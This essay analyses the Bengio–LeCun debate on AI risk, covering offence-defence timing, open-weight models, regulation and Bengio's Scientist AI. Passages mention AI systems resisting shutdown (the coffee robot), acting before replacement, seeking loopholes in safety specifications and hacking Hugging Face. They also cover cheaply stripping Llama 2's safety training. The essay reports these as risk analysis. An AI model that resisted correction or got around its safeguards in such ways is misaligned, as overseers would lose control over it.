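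Mitchell also argued on stage that people's misuse of AI does not make AI research an existential threat. This is fair as a point about blame, since murderers are responsible for their murders. But the resolution was about whether research and development poses a threat, and the natural test is whether the danger would exist without that work. If a murderer could not have threatened everyone without a machine that researchers invented, the research is one of the causes. Her distinction is more useful for policy, because it supports controlling who can use dangerous systems before trying to stop research. She told The Hub that she expected governments to regulate AI successfully, as they had regulated gene editing.

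### Whether there will be good AI to defend with

LeCun's answer assumes that defenders can build powerful AI that does what they want. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do this, and replies that good people cannot stop bad AI with powerful good AI if there isn't any. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that researchers might discover, and perhaps publish, a recipe for AI with callous disregard for humanity before anyone has a recipe for friendly AI that could fight on humanity's side.

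The problem would also hamper a thief or a spy, who needs an AI that follows instructions. But someone who wants to destroy humanity could use any sufficiently dangerous AI, even one that ignores instructions, and a careless company could release such an AI by accident. Defenders need an AI they can control, so LeCun's answer to the bad-actor reply fails if his argument that AI can be designed to be safe fails.

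Defenders might get around this by using narrower AI than the attacker's. LeCun suggested something similar in an early 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. He imagined that someone had built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, and proposed building a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the specialised AI would win, because the AGI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. He pointed out that a specialised machine, a $30 toy, could already beat people at chess.

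Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted the post in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He set the joke aside and objected to the word "malevolent", saying he knew of nobody who was concerned about malevolent AI. He said the concern was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people, as with the coffee robot that disables its off switch. The correction was reasonable in 2016, but it doesn't fit Bengio's later argument, in which the malevolence comes from a human.

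The joke contains a better idea than either man acknowledged. Bengio writes in the FAQ that existing AI systems, which are neither superhuman nor general-purpose, are already safe. Narrow defensive tools could therefore be useful even if Byrnes's problem remains unsolved. But chess has fixed rules and a single board, while a defender has to notice an attack wherever it comes. Attackers can also specialise by devoting a whole system to one kind of attack, while defenders must divide theirs among everything worth attacking, so LeCun's reasoning favours the attacker.

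Even powerful and well-behaved AI might not be enough for defenders. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons, including that responsible people would be reluctant to let such systems act aggressively, a reluctance attackers would not share.

### Head starts and warnings

Bengio agrees with much of what LeCun said about defence. In the FAQ's sixth and seventh answers, he writes that AI could help detect pathogens, secure computers and track fraud. He also writes that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help counter a rogue one of comparable intelligence. He adds that defenders probably need safe AI first, that research on it must grow massively, and that he would not trust it alone as a "silver bullet".

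Bengio worries most about a time when the AIs are not of comparable intelligence. Someone could find a better algorithm, run it with existing data and computing power, and get a system far ahead of all others. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and nobody else would have an equal system to check them. LeCun could reply that a well-funded laboratory is most likely to make such a discovery, so the good side would probably get the head start. That is plausible, but everyone's safety would then depend on one laboratory's judgment and security. Bengio wants strict procedures for that situation, with a committee deciding what to ask the system in its first tests.

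Much of this dispute is about timing. Suppose attackers get a new capability *L* months after defenders do, and defenders need *D* months to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes. LeCun is right if *D* is shorter than *L*, because defenders are ready before attackers get the capability. If *D* is longer, attackers have a window of *D* − *L* months to exploit those weaknesses. When a malicious group makes the discovery first, *L* is negative, so the window is longer than *D* months.

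Falling costs shorten *L*. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two. Defenders save money too, but many of the delays in *D* occur because people have to test and install repairs, and cheaper AI shortens those delays less.

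*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned AI might act while it is still weaker than humanity or about equal to it. If its developers are going to replace it within months, a small chance of success may serve its goals better than waiting to be replaced. Early failed attempts would support LeCun's answer, because they would show defenders what to prepare for and help them start earlier. A patient human attacker may give no such warning, because they can wait for better tools.

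### Evidence from computer security

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. LeCun's answer doesn't depend on AI favouring defence in this sense. Even if attackers got twice as much from each dollar as defenders did, defenders could still win by spending ten times as much.

Recent attacks give LeCun's answer mixed support. The AI-assisted espionage campaign of 2025 failed against most of its targets. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described that month, found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive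 Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the defender's AI contributed to the theft. Attackers can try to take over any powerful tool that defenders connect to their own systems.

However, defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers inserted flaws into widely used open-source programs and had competing AI systems look for them. The systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted and produced repairs for 11. The systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them, which is worrying because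 attackers only need to find them.

A case from July 2026 shows how much depends on *D*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000, after experts had missed it in two years of review. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No one was at risk because HAWK had not been deployed. If millions of devices had already relied on it, replacing it could have taken years, and the same discovery by an attacker would have been a serious danger.

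The best evidence for LeCun's answer is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing with a memory error. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, however clever the attacker is, whereas ordinary repair removes one flaw at a time and a cleverer attacker may find the next. Verification used to be so extremely slow that seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after Claude had patched bugs.

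This kind of defence also avoids much of Byrnes's objection. A separate program checks each proof, so people can rely on a valid one even if a badly aligned AI wrote it. They still have to make sure that it proves the right thing.

But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and the proofs have conditions. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, they show only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Proofs about a library also cannot stop an employee from falling for a sham job interview. These figures also do not measure the offence-defence balance. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves, or how many intrusions victims have never noticed.

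### Evidence from biology

Defence is slower in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial received authorisation in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. So *D* is likely to be many months even when everything goes well.

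Attackers also have slow physical work to do, which makes Mitchell's barriers more convincing here than in software. But her remark that dangerous information is already online misses part of the problem, because reading about laboratory work does not make someone good at it. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues (2025) posed practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. AI can evidently supply some advice that used to require an expert. The test did not measure whether a novice with that advice could do the work, which also takes equipment, materials and practice.

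Another barrier is the screening software that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that this software did not reliably recognise them. They worked with the software's makers on fixes before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. As LeCun predicted, well-meaning people with good tools found the weakness first and mostly fixed it. But the researchers tested the designs only on computers, so they do not know how many of the missed ones would have been dangerous. Better software also does not help at companies that do not screen their orders.

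## The later dispute over open models and regulation

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, so a developer that has published one can't refuse anyone access, as a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order. (LeCun and Bengio usually say "open source", a term that strictly also requires the developer to publish its code and details of its training data.) Bengio argues that the danger lies in who uses powerful AI, which would imply that publishing the most powerful models could be disastrous. LeCun argues that decent users outnumber and outspend the rest, in which case publishing those models strengthens the larger side.

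LeCun helped make this a practical question. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he recalls that Meta's leaders argued weekly over whether to release Llama 2, the company's new LLM. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed for release, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed. Meta published the model in July 2023, a month after the Toronto debate. That September, LeCun testified to a US Senate committee in favour of the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models", according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

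### The Facebook exchange of October 2023

In a Facebook post in October, LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant those who do not believe in extinction scenarios, or who think engineers can make AI powerful, reliable and safe, and who see open-source platforms as the best way to do it. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat, and Bengio answered it point by point.

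Bengio first argued for prudence, saying that nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe around future unaligned AI. Even if someone found a safe design, he added, others might deliberately give AI a drive to preserve itself, because some people seem to welcome the idea of machines taking over from humans. In this version of the bad-actor reply, such people would believe they were doing the right thing, rather than acting out of malice or carelessness.

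His second point was that the world invests 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. LeCun replied that a great deal of money already goes into making AI safe and reliable. They may have been counting different things, because work that stops a chatbot from making mistakes is both safety research and product development, and each man could classify it in the way that supported his argument.

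Bengio then compared publishing future AI systems to handing out dangerous weapons. He likened LeCun's position to the libertarian view that anyone should be allowed to own a machine gun, a view he remembered LeCun rejecting. He pointed out that governments do not let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets.

LeCun rejected the comparison to weapons, saying that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. He said people should work on designing safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes. Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor who also directed research at Microsoft Semantic Machines, defended the analogy. Bengio agreed with Eisner and added that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the harm, though it would not eliminate the risk.

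LeCun's answer is weak, because a tool that makes people more capable also makes murderers more capable. Bengio's best example is the passenger jet. Its purpose is harmless, yet governments still license pilots, and LeCun had used jet engines as his model of safe engineering. The machine gun is a worse comparison, because giving everyone one would do nothing for medicine or education, while AI is enormously useful for ordinary purposes and can find the flaws that attackers would exploit. Any argument for restricting AI has to account for the benefits that would be lost.

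### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun's main argument is that proprietary AI concentrates power, which in 2024 he called "a much bigger danger than everything else", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He developed the point in a keynote at the United Nations, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) transcribes. He said that people will soon read almost everything through AI assistants, that every assistant is biased, and that cultural diversity and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all. He wants many assistants for the same reason that people want many newspapers.

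His remedy is Project Tapestry, which held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. Participants train a shared model on their own computers and exchange parameters but not data. Anyone can then adapt the model to a particular language or population.

He also told the UN that the market prefers open platforms because they are cheaper and more secure. Open software is usually considered more secure because many people can inspect it for flaws. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code to find a mistake. Open weights do help researchers run experiments that a company might not permit on a closed model. But if they discover a dangerous flaw, the developer cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

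On misuse, LeCun said the dangers are "very widely overstated". He compares restricting AI to banning the printing press, and in a keynote at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that email brought spam and scams and people fixed those problems. But the spam example tells us little about disasters that would leave nobody alive to fix them. The printing press comparison depends on his view that LLMs mostly store and repeat what people already know. In the same keynote, he made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he said LLMs can invent things. Those are the skills that matter most for computer attacks, and Claude used them to break the HAWK signature scheme.

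LeCun has also attacked the motives of people who warn about open models. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November post in which LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Amodei said nobody can monitor or take back a model's weights after release. Anthropic would gain if its open competitors disappeared, but Amodei's statement is true regardless. The accusation also doesn't apply to Bengio, who has no such product to protect.

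LeCun's own design raises a more serious difficulty. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he advocates both open-source development and built-in guardrails that make AI "safe by construction". But anyone who downloads an objective-driven system can delete its guardrail costs, as in the coffee robot example. To keep both positions, LeCun needs either guardrails that still work after a hostile owner modifies the system or an exception to openness for systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

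### Cutting access a thousandfold

In the FAQ, Bengio proposes limiting access to AI systems only if they are superhuman and "not demonstrably safe", and he wants society to speed up work on specialised AI for social good. Ideally, neutral international organisations would keep the code and parameters of the dangerous systems. He describes these organisations as a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

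Alongside his risk formula, Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. The earlier model of *N* independent users, in which the risk is $1 - (1 - p)^N$, shows when this is true. Here *p* is the chance that a given user causes a disaster, which requires both giving the order and getting past society's defences.

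| Chance per user | Risk with 1,000,000 users | Risk with 1,000 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6-fold |

Bengio is right in the first row. When the total risk is small, it is roughly *pN*, so dividing the number of users by 1,000 divides the risk by nearly 1,000. In the other rows, the million users include, on average, 10 or 1,000 people who would each cause a disaster, and excluding most of them achieves little if one remains.

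Bengio thinks it "almost certain" that someone would give a catastrophic order. If that means a 99% chance with a million users, the chance with a thousand users would be about 0.46%, or 215 times lower. His remark is therefore too strong on his own assumptions, but the policy still looks very good.

The model leaves out defenders. Most of the 999,000 people who lose access are harmless, and some of them would have used AI to find weaknesses or stop attacks. Without them, each remaining user's chance of causing a disaster, *p*, is higher. In the first row, *p* would have to rise about a thousandfold to cancel the benefit, which is hard to believe if the people who keep access include competent defenders.

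The model's more damaging omission is that it treats all users alike. Careful vetting would make the remaining thousand safer than average, and the restriction would then work better than it does in the table. But a restriction mostly affects people who obey it. If ten of the million users are dangerous and all ten steal a copy, the restriction has removed only harmless people, and the risk is as high as before or higher. Bengio answers in the FAQ that groups developing such systems in secret would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists. That is plausible for a religious cult, but much less so for a large state.

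### The 2024 essay and California's bill

Bengio returned to these arguments in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, after many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun". He addressed the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones because there are more good people. He objected first that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well, and second that an attacker can choose the kind of attack that is hardest to stop. A biological weapon can be prepared in secret and released all at once, while defenders are still looking for a cure. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen may infect their own side, but an AI intent on eliminating humanity, or a person who wanted everyone dead, would not be deterred by that risk. Most criminals and governments still would be, so the argument applies to a small group of attackers,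 but they matter most for existential risk.

The essay also addresses LeCun's claim that companies will build safe machines because customers want them. Bengio points to fossil fuel companies and to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as cases where profit and safety conflicted. He then considers an AI given a goal *G* and a safety specification *S*. If the AI can easily reach *G* without violating any interpretation of *S*, there is no problem. If that is hard, the AI searches for an interpretation of *S* that permits what it needs to do, much as corporate lawyers search for loopholes. This is close to Byrnes's objection that a planner will find the futures its guardrails score incorrectly.

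The essay is more moderate about open models than the machine-gun comparison was. Bengio grants that publishing the systems of the time might do more good than harm, since it let academics study safety. He also concedes that people can trick closed models into misbehaving, but attacks on open models are easier to find, and developers cannot repair an open model after releasing it. He thinks elected governments, not company executives, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. Trusted researchers could examine closed systems under technical controls that stop them from taking the code, which would keep some of the benefit of having many people look for flaws.

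That summer, California considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. Bengio publicly supported the bill, as did Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. LeCun opposed it, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, and that making developers liable for other people's misuse would end open-source releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

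LeCun's rule makes sense for a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, where regulators can inspect a company's product. It does little to stop the person Bengio fears, since mass murder is already illegal. But LeCun was right that the bill threatened open models. A developer cannot supervise modified copies of a model, and might conclude that reasonable care means never publishing it. A supporter of the bill could accept that result for any model that really could help someone kill thousands of people.

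### How closely open models follow

Meta has since become less open, and French Tech Journal notes that the leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. This gap gives defenders a head start against attackers who can only use open models. Three months may be long enough to repair a widely used program, but it is far too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

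Safeguards on open models have been fairly easy to remove. In October 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, leaving its general abilities largely intact. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its safeguards are removed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them hazardous biology and lost no unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than computer security, where dangerous skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

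Closed models are not secure either, as the 2025 espionage campaign using Anthropic's model showed. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and ban their accounts. If they had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody could have blocked their access.

### Bengio's own safe design

Bengio argues that safe designs are not enough, but he has also been working on one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains events and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. The paper lists three uses for it: speeding up science, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop Scientist AI.

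In an April 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how Scientist AI would be trained. An ordinary LLM that reads "the Earth is flat" learns to predict that people write such things. Scientist AI would instead receive the true statement that somebody wrote that the Earth is flat. A much smaller set of statements, such as computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs, would be labelled as facts. The system would have to find the best explanation for everything people wrote, including the probability that each claim is correct. A user could then ask about the shape of the Earth in the factual form and get the system's own estimate. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) writes that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie when it expressed high confidence.

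To make "without goals" precise, Bengio uses a score that *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a meeting in Montreal, records. For a predictor *Q* and some goal, it is

$$G(Q) = P(\text{goal} \mid \text{deploy } Q) - P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no prediction})$$

A high score means that deploying the predictor makes the goal much more likely, which suggests that its answers are steering events. Bengio argues that this is extremely unlikely to happen by accident. Winning at Go, for instance, might take 100 good moves in a row. If a random move has a 1% chance of being good, the chance of 100 in a row is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. But training is not random and could reward steering, so Bengio also requires that the system never receive any training signal about the consequences of its predictions.

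The design is unproven at scale. Mathematics has many more verified facts than politics or psychology, so the system must learn what a fact is from mathematics and apply that idea to those fields. Bengio expects that if this fails, the system will report low confidence instead of inventing answers. LawZero can also fine-tune an existing model, which costs much less than training one from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover the fine-tuned version.

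LeCun and Bengio both spoke at the Montreal workshop on 5 February 2026 and sat on the same panel, where they discussed how AI should represent the world. LeCun said that his guardrails, unlike those of LLMs, could not be circumvented. Later that month, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* quotes LeCun's response that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but blamed their lack of objectives and recommended "the exact opposite": systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

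This dispute is partly about the meaning of "objective". Scientist AI has an objective in LeCun's sense, since its training rewards good explanations, but Bengio claims that it has no preference about what happens in the world. Similarly, a weather model can be trained to predict rain accurately without having any preference about whether it rains.

Bengio and LeCun disagree about what is wrong with LLMs. Bengio thinks that training LLMs to imitate people and win their approval gives them hidden goals, including self-preservation. LeCun thinks the problem is that they obey instructions without guardrails. In October 2026 he told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If LeCun is right, it matters a great deal who gives LLMs their instructions.

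By April the two designs had moved closer together. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now plans to build an agent from his predictor, using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In 2023 he had warned that a wrapper could turn an oracle into an agent in much the same way. The result would resemble objective-driven AI, but the predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers were, and the agent would reject actions it could not judge reliably. This is meant to stop harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly accepts, which LeCun had listed as an unsolved problem. It works only if the reliability estimates stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and rejecting everything unfamiliar would limit the agent's ability to invent things.

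### Why Bengio still wants rules

Bengio now accepts much of LeCun's design argument. He told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that he sees a path to preventing unintended loss of control. But he said his guarantee covers only what an AI does "of its own accord". Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. Bengio raised the same objection to LeCun's design in Toronto.

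This creates a problem for Bengio's rule of restricting only systems that are not demonstrably safe. Scientist AI might be safe while LawZero runs it but dangerous after someone else modifies it. If "demonstrably safe" means safe in anyone's hands, hardly any powerful system will qualify, and his policy is much stricter than it sounds.

Bengio has also come to share LeCun's fear of concentrated power. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. He proposed a coalition of countries, at first democracies, that would agree to develop advanced AI safely, never use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He argued that if ten governments shared decisions, one bad member could not easily take over. Wiblin objected that the coalition could oppress everyone outside it, and that companies at least do not have armies.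 Bengio replied that the countries would need a clear agreement about their mission and commitments, but he did not guarantee that this would work.

Such a treaty would also need enforcement. In his 2024 essay, Bengio admits that software is easy to modify and hide, and he suggests monitoring the advanced chips needed for training, which only a few companies can make. But he notes that using or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and does not require the best chips. Controls on chips could therefore slow the training of new systems, but they would do little about a dangerous model whose parameters were already public.
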